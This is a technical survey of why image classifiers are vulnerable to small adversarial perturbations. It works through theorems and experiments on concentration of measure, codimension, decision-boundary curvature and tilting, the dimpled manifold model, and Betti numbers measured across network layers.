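A class that evenly fills a smaller cube with sides of length s has a peak density of s^(−n), which grows exponentially with the dimension. If a class uses 99.6% of the range of each of the 3,072 CIFAR-10 coordinates, the bound is below zero at ε = 1.74 and guarantees nothing. This ε is the Euclidean length of a change of 8/255 to every coordinate. If the class uses half of each range, the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the distance between two random images.

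Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues express the condition in terms of γ = ε²/n, the mean squared change per coordinate. If U grows like exp(λn), the subtracted term becomes

exp(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ)).

This term grows with n when λ is larger than πγ, and they estimate that λ is far above πγ for real image classes.

For a class on a surface of lower dimension than the cube, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to each image, which gives the class some volume, and applying the theorem to the noisy class. But if the surface is flat, with 3,050 directions perpendicular to it, and the noise in each of them is at most 8/255, then U is still at least (255/16)^3,050. The theorem then needs an ε of about 52, almost the length of the cube's longest diagonal, which is about 55.

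Shafahi and colleagues also prove that adding dimensions does not necessarily reduce robustness. They replace each pixel of an MNIST digit with a b × b block of identical pixels, which multiplies the L2 length of every image by b. If every classifier of the small images is vulnerable at distance ε with probability at least p, then every classifier of the enlarged images is vulnerable at distance bε with probability at least p, and the converse also holds. They prove this by resizing images to fit a classifier built for the other size. The limit on robustness stays the same relative to the length of the images, because U rises exactly as fast as the exponential term falls. Ordinary networks became easier to fool on the larger images, but they attribute this to weak training.

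### When adversarial examples are avoidable

A theorem about every classifier also applies to human vision, which is robust to small perturbations of photographs. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, take this to suggest that natural images violate the theorem's assumptions, and ask what properties a data distribution must have for a robust classifier to exist. They use the L2 norm and scale the inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1.

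If some classifier is wrong or vulnerable at distance ε on at most a share δ of inputs, then at least one class must have a share of at least 1 − δ of its members inside a set of volume at most C·exp(−nε), where C is the volume of that class's decision region. If the K classes are equally common, every class must meet a similar condition, with Kδ in place of δ.

This is because the safe inputs of a class lie more than ε inside its decision region, and stripping a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional region removes almost all its volume. A ball of radius 0.9 in 3,072 dimensions has about 10^(−141) times the volume of a ball of radius 1. Pal and colleagues call such classes concentrated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localised", to avoid confusion with concentration of measure, an almost opposite idea.

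Localisation does not guarantee robustness, since all the classes could occupy the same tiny set, and then even an accurate classifier might not exist.

The **sufficient condition** is that each class has a share of at least 1 − δ of its members in its own set, and at most a share γ of its members within 2ε of the sets of other classes. (This γ is a probability, unlike the one above.) Some classifier is then wrong or vulnerable at distance ε on at most a share δ + γ of inputs. This classifier gives each class's label to everything within ε of that class's set, and overlaps between these regions add at most γ to that share. The proof uses the separation between the sets and does not directly limit their volume, although the necessary condition implies that at least one class must be localised.

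Pal and colleagues give an example on the surface of a sphere in which most inputs are safe even though the classes touch. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P, with its members' distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class is infinite at P, which makes the corresponding bound of Shafahi and colleagues vacuous. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from P separates the classes. For ε = 0.01, only about 10% of the small class is close enough to the cut to be vulnerable, and in high dimensions almost none of the large class is.

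In another example, two thin slabs cross at right angles. If the slabs are very thin and ε = 0.01, only the inputs near the crossing, about 2% of all inputs, are at risk. Classes can therefore intersect and still allow a classifier that is robust on nearly all inputs.

These theorems prove that a robust classifier exists but do not give a general way to find one. For localised and well-separated classes, brittleness must therefore come from what networks learn, not from a limit on all classifiers.

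### The codimension argument

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue that networks learn the data manifold well but the space around it badly. They assume that each class lies on its own low-dimensional manifold. To resist every perturbation up to ε, a classifier must correctly classify every point within ε of these manifolds. Those points form a tube with as many dimensions as the input space, but the training data lie only on the manifolds at its core.

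Suppose one class is a circle of radius 1, the other is a circle of radius 3 around the same centre, and a third coordinate is 0 for every input. A classifier that compares the distance from the centre with 2 tolerates L2 perturbations up to 1. Another classifier compares the distance plus ten times the third coordinate with 2. The two classifiers agree on every training and test point from the circles, but raising the third coordinate by just over 0.1 moves a point of the inner circle across the second classifier's boundary. Every additional dimension off the surface adds another coordinate that a network could depend on in this way.

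Whether it does so depends on the learning method. Let r be half the smallest distance between two classes, and suppose every point of the manifolds is within δ of a training point of its own class. An input perturbed by at most ε is then within ε + δ of a training point of the right class, and at least 2r − ε from every other class. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, therefore classifies all such inputs correctly if δ ≤ 2(r − ε), whatever the codimension.

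Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare this with an idealised form of adversarial training that guarantees correct labels only within r of each training point. This training needs δ ≤ r − ε, so the training points must be twice as dense. For two parallel k-dimensional flat patches, they prove that adversarial training of this kind needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many points as the nearest-neighbour method, which is about 1,000 times for k = 20.

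A further theorem explains why balls around training points are a poor substitute for the tube. For a manifold of k dimensions in a d-dimensional space, with N training points and an ε small enough for the tube not to run into itself, the balls of radius ε fill at most a share

π^(k/2) · Γ(1 + (d − k)/2) / Γ(1 + d/2) · N · ε^k / vol(M)

of the tube, where Γ extends the factorial to fractions and vol(M) is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold. This tends to zero as the codimension grows. With d = 3,072, k = 20 and a flat patch only ε wide in each direction, 5,000 balls fill less than 10^(−23) of the tube.

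Real networks do better than this suggests because their behavior outside the balls isn't arbitrary. The best CIFAR-10 networks resist attacks on most test images, none of which they trained on. The theorem proves that labeling the balls correctly does not ensure robustness elsewhere, but it does not prove that adversarial training fails.

Robust boundaries can also require larger networks. In two dimensions, the decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of straight segments. Separating the circles of radius 1 and 3 takes at least three segments, but tolerating perturbations of 0.9 takes at least eight, and tolerating perturbations of 0.99 takes at least 23. For concentric spheres in d dimensions, the number of linear regions needed grows exponentially with d when the boundary has to stay close to the midpoint between them. A robust classifier may therefore need too large a network, as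 a defender of the topological claim might argue, but the size depends on the width of the gap left for the boundary, and the two circles have the same topology whether the boundary needs three segments or 23.

The best boundary also depends on the norm used to measure attacks. For concentric spheres of radius 1 and 3 in 500 dimensions, the best boundary against L2 attacks is at an L2 distance of 1 from each sphere, while the best boundary against L-infinity attacks comes within about 0.12 of the inner sphere in L2 distance.

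### Experiments on codimension

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on the two circles, with 1,000 random points on each, and found that the networks became steadily easier to attack as the number of always-zero coordinates grew. In a second test, the classes were two flat squares a distance of 2 apart, and the networks received adversarial training with a budget of 1. Attacks below that budget still succeeded, and the attacks needed were smaller at higher codimension. Increasing the training set from 450 to 6,498 points helped, but the networks were still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points.

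Some of the other evidence is weaker. On the circles, 93% of the perturbations at codimension 500 were within 10 degrees of the normal space, the set of directions perpendicular to the data surface. But a random perturbation would be that close more than 99.9% of the time, since only one of the 501 directions runs along the circle. The normal space also includes the direction straight towards the other circle, so the angle does not show that an attack used the empty coordinates. On MNIST, nearest neighbours kept 78% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, but the adversarial examples were made for a different model, a network whose accuracy they reduced to 0%. At that budget an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, so no classifier can keep 78% accuracy against every attack.

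There can be many directions off the surface without most of them being dangerous. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove that for an input near a flat boundary, the chance that a random perturbation of fixed length crosses the boundary falls exponentially with the dimension. In their experiments on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, attacks succeeded on about 90% of test images. They also tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of the successfully attacked images, up to five times as long as the successful attack, and these changed the label of only 2.6% of those images.

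At ten times the length, the figure was 41%. A flat boundary at the distance the attack found would give about 0.003%, so either the attacks missed much shorter perturbations or the boundaries were far from flat.

### Weights that training never changes

Several theorems show that networks with random weights have adversarial examples. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends these results to convolutional networks, the usual design for images. But training changes the weights, so these theorems do not directly explain why trained networks are brittle.

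Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found a case in which part of the initial randomness survives. Their network computes

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ · x),

and the sign of N(x) is its answer. It has m hidden units and d inputs. The weights wᵢ start as random Gaussian vectors with variance 1/d per coordinate, and the output weights uᵢ are fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m. All the training data lie in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ directions unused.

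Gradient descent changes each wᵢ by adding multiples of training inputs. Those inputs have no component in the unused directions, so the part of wᵢ in those directions keeps its initial random value. That part has no effect on the training loss because its dot product with every training input is zero, but it does affect the output when an attacker moves an input off the subspace.

Melamed and colleagues prove that at any point of the subspace where k of the network's m units are active, the network's slope in the unused directions is almost certainly at least √(kℓ/(2md)), where ℓ of the d input directions are unused. If half the units are active and nearly all directions are unused, that is about 0.5. Inputs with coordinates of about 1 have length about √d, while training effectively stops once the outputs for the least confident training points are on the order of (log d)². A push that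 is small relative to the input's length could therefore change the answer.

A steep slope at one point does not guarantee that moving along it will change the sign of the output, because units can switch on or off along the way. A second theorem therefore constructs a perturbation that does change the sign for most random choices of the initial weights. The perturbation is the same for every input except for its sign and length. The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), where ℓ is the number of unused directions, m is the number of hidden units and d is the input dimension. Melamed and colleagues describe this requirement as a limitation of their proof. With 3,072 input dimensions and 3,050 unused directions, the theorem covers networks with at most eight hidden units and guarantees the sign change with a probability of about 91%.

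Starting with smaller weights proportionally reduces the slope in the unused directions. For 3,072 inputs, lowering the initial standard deviation from 1/√d to 1/(d√2) makes the weights left over in those directions about 78 times smaller. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, also helps because it multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, a 78-fold reduction takes about 87,000 steps.

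Experiments with three-layer networks supported the prediction about smaller initial weights. On MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions, shrinking the first layer's initial weights meant that attacks off the subspace and unrestricted attacks needed larger perturbations. It made almost no difference to attacks within the subspace, where the data determine the weights.

Real images do not lie exactly in a small flat subspace. For CIFAR-10, Melamed and colleagues report that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. The other directions account for the remaining 5%, so training still has some influence over the weights along them. A curved 20-dimensional surface can also bend through all 3,072 dimensions, so that no direction is unused across the whole surface. Their paper leaves extending the theorem to curved manifolds as an open problem. Image classifiers are also usually trained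 with L2 regularisation and are still brittle, so leftover initial weights are unlikely to be the whole cause.

### What is proved, and from which assumptions

| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Inputs in the cube; class density not too high; decision region at most half the cube | Every classifier, even a perfect one, is wrong or vulnerable on most of the class |
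| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Concentrated input distribution; error rate above α(b) | Most inputs are close to an error |
| Pal and colleagues, necessary condition | A robust classifier exists | At least one class is localised |
| Pal and colleagues, sufficient condition | Each class mostly in its own set and far from the others | A robust classifier exists |
| Khoury and Hadfield-Menell | Classes on separate manifolds; dense enough training points | Nearest neighbours is robust at any codimension; correct balls around the data can leave most of the tube uncovered |
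| Melamed and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU network; data in a flat subspace; many unused directions | Training leaves steep slopes off the subspace |

These theorems depend on volumes, densities, distances and numbers of dimensions. Of these, only the intrinsic dimension is a topological property of the data, and none of the theorems uses Betti numbers. In the experiment with two circles, each class had one piece and one loop at every codimension, yet the networks became easier to attack as the codimension rose. The trend was the same for the flat squares, which have no loops.

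## How the curvature and tilt of a decision boundary affect robustness

A decision boundary can come close to an input by curving towards it, or by tilting towards the surface on which the data lie. Either can happen without changing the labels the classifier gives to the data.

### Slope and curvature

Training minimises a loss, a number that rises as the network gives less probability to the right class. With two classes and the usual log loss, the network's answer changes when the loss reaches log 2, about 0.69. Suppose the loss at some input is c below that threshold. In its steepest direction it rises with slope g, and the slope itself grows at a rate v, the curvature. A step of length s in that direction raises the loss by about gs + vs²/2. Setting this equal to c gives the smallest damaging step:

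s = (√(g² + 2vc) − g) / v.

For g = 1 and c = 0.5, the step s is 0.5 with no curvature (v = 0), 0.31 at v = 4 and 0.09 at v = 100. At high curvature, s is close to √(2c/v), so the curvature must increase about a hundredfold to make the step ten times shorter.

Without curvature, the step to the threshold is c/g, so a steep slope alone can make a network brittle. A straight loss with slope 10 crosses the threshold after a step of 0.05, while a loss with slope 1 and curvature 100 takes about 0.09. A gentle slope does not guarantee robustness either, because the step is only 0.1 when g = 0 and v = 100. Negative curvature lengthens the step. With g = 1, the step grows from 0.5 at v = 0 to 0.67 at v = −0.75, and below v = −1 the loss stops rising before it reaches the threshold.

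An attacker can choose among thousands of directions. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) proves that if the second-order approximation holds and v is the largest curvature in any direction, the formula gives a lower bound on the smallest L2 perturbation. Replacing g with the slope along the most curved direction gives an upper bound. The two bounds are equal when the steepest direction is also the most curved. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the cosine of the angle between those directions averaged 0.43. With that cosine, the smallest step in the example above would be between 0.31 and 0.40 at v = 4, and between 0.090 and 0.096 at v = 100.

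The curvature in this formula is that of the loss, which differs from the curvature of the decision boundary. If the loss curves only along its steepest direction, the boundary is a flat plane, and the curvature brings that plane closer. The boundary bends when the loss also curves across the slope. If v is this sideways curvature, the boundary's radius of curvature is g/v near the point where the steepest direction meets it. The bend shortens the attack only if this radius is smaller than the distance to that point, c/g. With g = 1 and c = 0.5, the nearest boundary point stays 0.5 away for any v below 2. It is 0.43 away at v = 4 and 0.10 away at v = 100.

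A ReLU network's outputs have no curvature inside a linear region, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature by comparing slopes at points a small but finite distance apart. They found that adversarial training sharply lowers this curvature and that penalising it during training raises robustness.

### Why random noise does so little harm

If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from an input, an attacker can reach it by moving the input a distance r straight towards it. A random direction in d dimensions is nearly perpendicular to that path, and only about 1/√d of its length moves the input towards the boundary, so random noise has to be about √d times as long, which is 55 times for CIFAR-10. If r is 0.3, the attacker changes a typical pixel value by about 1.4 steps out of 255, while random noise has to change it by about 76.

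*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends this to an attacker who can choose the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. That perturbation has to be about √(d/m) times as long as the best unrestricted one, or about ten times as long if m is 1% of d. In one demonstration, the attacker could only combine the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions. This subspace had roughly one dimension for every 228 in the image, which was enough to change a network's answer without visibly altering the picture.

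The proof of Fawzi and colleagues requires a boundary that is nearly flat at the scale of r. If the boundary were a sphere centred on the input, it would be equally far away in every direction, and random noise would be as harmful as a chosen perturbation. They measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it, at the point where that radius is smallest. For two classes, ImageNet-sized pictures and a random 1% of the dimensions, this radius must be about 550 times r for the guarantee to hold with 80% probability.

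For four image classifiers, the average perturbation was within 10% of the rule's prediction, √(d/m) times the unrestricted perturbation, even in subspaces with only 1% of the input dimensions. This suggests that the boundaries have limited curvature, but some inputs could be exceptions to the average, and the table of results does not include purely random noise. Random-noise tests by Sutton and colleagues leave it uncertain whether CIFAR-10 boundaries are flat.

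The ratio √d explains why random noise seldom finds an adversarial example. It doesn't explain why the boundary is so close, because the ratio is the same whether the boundary is at a distance of 0.3 or 30.

### Boundary tilting

In the earlier example of two circles, one coordinate was zero for every data point. Adding ten times that coordinate to a classifier tilted its boundary close to the data without changing any labels. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) proposes this kind of tilt as an explanation of brittleness and analyses it for flat boundaries.

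If the means of two classes are 2a apart, a flat boundary halfway between them and perpendicular to the line joining them is a distance a from each mean. Tilting the boundary by an angle θ about the midpoint reduces that distance to a·cos θ, which at 81 degrees is only 16% of a.

How many labels change when a decision boundary tilts depends on how much the data vary in the direction of the tilt. Tanay and Griffin consider normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Increasing the boundary's tilt along the second direction from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of 0.2% of the data but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point. Both decision regions are half-spaces before and after the tilt, so their topology stays the same even though robustness falls.

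Tanay and Griffin first proposed this account in reply to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who argued in 2014 that linear behaviour in high dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples. If an attacker changes each of n inputs by ε and the weights have average size w, the output shifts by εwn, which grows with n. Tanay and Griffin reply that the output for an ordinary image also grows with n, so the shift stays constant relative to that output. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the perturbation needed to fool a linear classifier rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to image width.

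They also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half, and its right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary with the widest gap between the classes, learned to ignore the left half. An attacker can reach this boundary only by turning the right half grey, which a person would also find ambiguous.

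Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no classifier can label reliably. The decision boundary tilted by only 3 degrees when the SVM could tolerate some training errors, but by 87 degrees when it had to fit every training image, and faint, meaningless-looking perturbations then fooled it. The same thing happened with MNIST 3s and 7s, where the tilt grew from 4 to 83 degrees as they weakened the regularisation in seven steps. At the weakest settings, error on the training digits approached zero while error on new digits rose.

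The SVM tilted along directions in which the data varied slightly. It never tilted along directions in which the data did not vary at all, because doing so cannot help fit the training set. The leftover random weights that Melamed and colleagues studied are a different cause, because training leaves them unchanged only in directions in which the data do not vary.

Tanay and Griffin suggest that overfitting causes a non-linear form of tilting in deep networks. They did not test this, and their main evidence is that the perturbations look alike. One of their results also complicates the link with overfitting, because it shows that a severely tilted boundary can still be accurate on new data. When they rescaled the digits so that every direction had equal variance, the SVM's accuracy improved slightly, but its boundary was now so close to the digits that perturbations of about 10⁻¹⁸ changed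 their labels.

*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) links brittleness to ill-conditioning, meaning large differences in variance between directions. These differences make gradient descent slow to learn along the low-variance directions.

### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) compare a curved decision boundary to a thin sheet of pliable metal that training hammers into shape. In their model, the boundary first settles along the image manifold, usually quickly. It then more slowly forms shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side, passing, for example, just below images of cats and just above images of guacamole.

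An attacker then only has to move a cat picture a tiny distance down through the sheet. The vast region below it contains what Shamir and colleagues call pseudo-images, which the network labels guacamole although they look nothing like it. The perturbation looks like noise because it is roughly perpendicular to the direction of real guacamole pictures. Shamir and colleagues argue that networks develop a steep slope perpendicular to the manifold because a steeper slope allows shallower dimples, which are easier to make.

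A chessboard with squares of side 1 gives a simple version. Put the board at height z = 0, with the two classes at the centres of the red and blue squares, and let the classifier be the sign of

f(x, y, z) = sin(πx) · sin(πy) + Kz.

At the centre of a square, the first term is 1 or −1. If K = 0, the boundary is a set of vertical walls between the squares, 0.5 from each centre. If K = 10, it is a gently rippling sheet that passes only 0.1 above or below each centre.

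On an 8 × 8 board, each class's decision region consists of 32 separate columns when K = 0 and is a single piece without holes when K = 10. The data has the same topology in both cases, but the brittle classifier (K = 10) has the simpler decision regions.

The example also exposes a gap in the argument about ease of training. On the board, f does not depend on K, so the network has the same pattern to learn however shallow the dimples are. Something other than ease of training must therefore make K large, at least when the manifold is flat. One candidate is the random initial weights in the theorem that Melamed and colleagues present as a continuation of this model.

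### Experiments on the dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues measured how far perturbations point away from the data surface using a ratio R, the length of a perturbation divided by the length of its component along the surface. For a k-dimensional surface in n dimensions, a random perturbation has an R of about √(n/k).

Shamir and colleagues first made artificial data by mapping a 128-dimensional cube into 3,072 dimensions, where a random perturbation has an R of 4.9. With trigonometric and polynomial mappings, which give curved surfaces, a single attack step had an average R of 32.8 and 18.1 respectively, so these attacks were much closer to perpendicular to the surface than random perturbations are. With a linear mapping and a flat division between the classes, R was 1.0001, so the attack stayed almost entirely within the surface. They had expected this, because dimples bring no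 advantage in that case. The result is harder to reconcile with the later theorem of Melamed and colleagues, which guarantees a slope of about 0.5 off a flat surface with this many unused directions. Either the slope within the surface was about 70 times as steep as that, or the network fell outside the theorem's assumptions, perhaps because of its depth or initial weights.

For real images, they had to estimate the surface. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image to k numbers and reconstruct it, and used the directions in which the reconstruction could vary. They then ran three versions of projected gradient descent, one without restrictions, one that moved only along these directions, and one that moved only perpendicular to them.

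| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface dimensions / input dimensions | 16 / 784 | 128 / 3,072 | 3,584 / 150,528 |
| R of unrestricted attacks | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| R of a random perturbation | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Mean L2 length, unrestricted attack | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| Mean L2 length, off the surface | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Mean L2 length, along the surface | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |

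Attacks along the surface needed perturbations 3.6 to 6.2 times as long as unrestricted ones, and they changed the images in meaningful ways, for instance by adding a loop to a 7 to make a 9. But by the rule of Fawzi and colleagues, an attacker confined to a random subspace of the same size would need perturbations 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5 times as long on the three datasets. The surface was harder to attack along than a random subspace only on CIFAR-10, which was also the only dataset where R exceeded the random value. Shamir and colleagues also stress that the part of the perturbation along the surface produced just 8%, 4% and 2% of the perturbation's total effect. For a nearly linear classifier this share is about 1/R², so it largely repeats the measurement of R.

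The estimated surfaces are also crude. In a revised version of the paper, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel report that the reconstructed CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.88 from the originals, about 26 times the distance to the decision boundary (0.30). The mean squared error they give implies a smaller gap, about 0.55, but that is still larger than the distance to the boundary.

The revision also tracks how boundaries change during training. In two small experiments, with data on a line in a plane and on a plane in three-dimensional space, the boundary moved close to the data within a few passes through the training set and then formed dimples. The boundary of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 can't be viewed directly, so the revision measures its average distance from the test images. That distance fell quickly and then fluctuated. This is consistent with the boundary first clinging to the data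 and then dimpling, but also with any other process that brings the boundary close early in training.

### Criticism and later tests

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that attacks confined to an approximate data manifold succeeded more often than attacks off it, and concluded that leaving the manifold may not fully explain adversarial examples. This conflicts with Shamir and colleagues' finding that perturbations along their surfaces had to be much longer. Both results rely on approximations of the manifold, so they may conflict because the approximations differ in where the manifold lies.

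*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) stresses that it is hard to tell whether an image is on the manifold, and notes that defences built on the idea have a poor record. It also describes an experiment by Stutz, Hein and Schiele with images from a known generator, in which most adversarial examples left the manifold. But random perturbations also leave it. The same researchers found adversarial examples on the manifold too, and *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that they regard these as ordinary generalisation errors.

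*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) set out to build mathematical tools for examining the dimpled manifold hypothesis, including measurements of the angle at which a path between two images meets the decision boundary. Bell leaves a conjecture about adversarial attacks to further research.

### Where the accounts disagree

| | Curvature | Boundary tilting | Dimpled manifold |
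|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the smallest perturbations | Where the loss is steep or sharply curved | Where the data vary little | Perpendicular to the data surface |
| Boundary near the data | Bends sharply towards inputs | May be flat | Bends gently around examples |
| Effect of adversarial training | Reduces curvature | Turns the boundary back | Deepens the dimples |

A dimple's sides rise around the example, so it bends towards the data, but too gently to shorten the attack. On the chessboard with K = 10, the dimple's radius of curvature at the centre of a square is about 1, ten times the distance to the boundary. If the dimpled manifold model is right, flattening the boundary without moving it away from the data should improve robustness only slightly.

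Researchers disagree most sharply about adversarial training. Shamir and colleagues expect it to leave the boundary largely unchanged except for deeper dimples, which require the boundary to curve more sharply. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training flattened the boundary, but they examined cross-sections along random directions. If the data surface has about 20 dimensions, only about 8% of the length of a random direction in CIFAR-10 space lies along that surface, so these cross-sections could easily miss the dimples. Measuring the boundary's curvature along the data surface before and after adversarial training would be a fairer test.

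Perturbations that fool adversarially trained networks tend to resemble the target class. Shamir and colleagues attribute this to deeper dimples, which make the route along the surface relatively more attractive. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) instead conjectures that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. Since both explanations account for the resemblance, it cannot show which one is right.

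Accuracy is better evidence for deciding between the two explanations. If deep networks are brittle because they tilt through overfitting, some other classifier is at least as accurate and less brittle, and better regularisation should find it. The dimpled manifold model instead predicts that making a network more robust lowers its accuracy, because a boundary with sharper turns may miss small clusters of examples. Bunzel's survey showed that robust networks are less accurate on unaltered images. This favours the dimpled manifold model, though it may only show that adversarial training is a poor way to remove the tilt.

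## Experiments on data whose shape is known

Tests of the dimpled manifold model on photographs relied on estimated surfaces, and some estimates were further from the images than the decision boundary was. With artificial data, researchers choose the surface, so they know its Betti numbers and the gap between the classes, and they can ensure that a perfect classifier exists.

Persistent homology gives different answers at different scales, and Naitzat and colleagues point out that artificial data also lets them check which scale gives the right one. They can't check this with real images. Mathematicians needed many years to work out the shape of a collection of image patches just three pixels wide, and the answer is still debated. But much artificial data has only two or three dimensions, too few for the effects of high dimension to appear.

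### Betti numbers from layer to layer

Naitzat and colleagues built three datasets, each with two entangled classes.

| Dataset | Class A | Class B | Betti numbers of A | Betti numbers of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discs | Nine discs | A larger disc with nine holes, one around each disc of A | β₀ = 9 | β₀ = 1, β₁ = 9 |
| Linked rings | Nine solid rings | Nine solid rings, each linked to one ring of A | β₀ = 9, β₁ = 9 | β₀ = 9, β₁ = 9 |
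| Nested spheres | Nine hollow spheres | A larger sphere around each sphere of A and a ball inside it | β₀ = 9, β₂ = 9 | β₀ = 18, β₂ = 9 |

For each combination of dataset and network design, the researchers trained at least 30 networks until each classified every training point and about 99.99% of new points correctly. They then estimated the Betti numbers of class A at every layer. To keep simple stretching from affecting the result, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the distance between two points as the number of links between them. They chose settings that gave the correct Betti numbers for the input and used the same settings for all later layers.

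The Betti numbers nearly always fell to those of a single solid piece by the output. They fell fastest with ReLU, followed by leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.2 instead of setting them to zero. They fell slowest with the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function, where they sometimes rose from one layer to the next. The loops of the linked rings lasted longest. On the discs, narrow networks simplified class A sooner than wide ones did.

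The result for the hyperbolic tangent is odd because the function never maps two numbers to the same value, and a random 15 × 15 weight matrix is almost always invertible. In exact arithmetic, nine discs should therefore remain nine pieces through all the hidden layers of a network 15 units wide. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the fall in the number of pieces to rounding, since a computer stores the hyperbolic tangent of a large number as exactly 1. But the layers may also have squeezed the discs so close together that the nearest-neighbour links joined them, which would produce the same measurement.

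The same group also analysed MNIST images of the digit 0. Before the first layer, the sum of the images' Betti numbers was 525 at the smallest of three scales, 6 at the middle one and 1 at the largest, where a ReLU network could not simplify the topology any further.

Beshkov repeated the experiment on the three artificial datasets with smaller samples and, using persistent homology, again found that the Betti numbers fell rapidly. Beshkov then used the quotient homology method described earlier to count only exact mergers, where the network gives different inputs the same output. Counted this way, the Betti numbers fell much more slowly on all three datasets. Much of the fall that Naitzat and colleagues measured was therefore probably geometric, with pieces moving close together several layers before they merged, if they merged at all.

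Beshkov's count covers only linear regions that contain a sampled point, so it can miss mergers elsewhere and leave the Betti numbers too high. The true rate of simplification could therefore be somewhat faster than Beshkov's curves suggest. The count can also include mergers with points outside the data manifold.

Neither study measured adversarial robustness, whether by attacking its networks or in any other way. The counts would be a poor substitute, because they describe one class at a time and omit how close the network brings class A to class B. Naitzat and colleagues required only a nonzero gap between the classes in the input. Beshkov notes the related argument that a classifier's final linear step needs the classes to be separable by a plane, whatever their topology.

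In the most recent experiment on the nine discs, described in *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*, Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks that compute their activations by repeated passes in both directions. These networks merged the discs an average of 3.6 layers later than ordinary networks of the same size and accuracy. The team used persistent homology, so some of that delay could be geometric, and they did not attack the networks. Attacking both kinds would be a simple test of the topological claim. If early simplification makes a network brittle, the ordinary networks should be easier to fool.

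### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, attacked networks that classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on. The spheres have radii 1 and 1.3. In any number of dimensions, each sphere is one piece with one hole, so its Betti numbers add up to 2. The experimenters could therefore raise the dimension without making the classes more complicated by this measure.

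"Adversarial Spheres" trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, using 50 million random points. The network then classified 20 million new points without an error. Projected gradient descent still found errors, even when it put the point back on its own sphere after every step so that the altered input always belonged to its original class. On the inner sphere, these errors were on average 0.18 from the starting point, while two random points on that sphere are typically about 1.41 apart.

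Flat slices through the centre of the spheres show how errors can be both close and rare. In a slice along two random directions, the decision boundary was nearly a circle midway between the spheres. In a slice along two directions found by the attack, the network mislabeled the entire outer circle. Such a slice takes up a vanishingly small share of a sphere in 500 dimensions, so random test points never fall on it.

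The results depended on the number of dimensions. With fewer than 100, the attack found no errors in the fully trained networks, although that doesn't prove there were none. The average distance to an error settled at about 0.7 with 100 dimensions and about 0.18 with 500. Codimension can't account for this change, because a sphere always has a codimension of 1, and neither can Betti numbers.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every classifier of these spheres. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, with μ at most one half, the average distance from a random point of that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

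Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution function. The proof uses concentration of measure. Among all sets of a given size on a sphere, the one furthest from the other points on average is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a plane. Each coordinate of a random point follows roughly a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that holds 1% of the sphere therefore starts only 2.33/√n from the plane through the centre, and nearly all points lie close to that plane.

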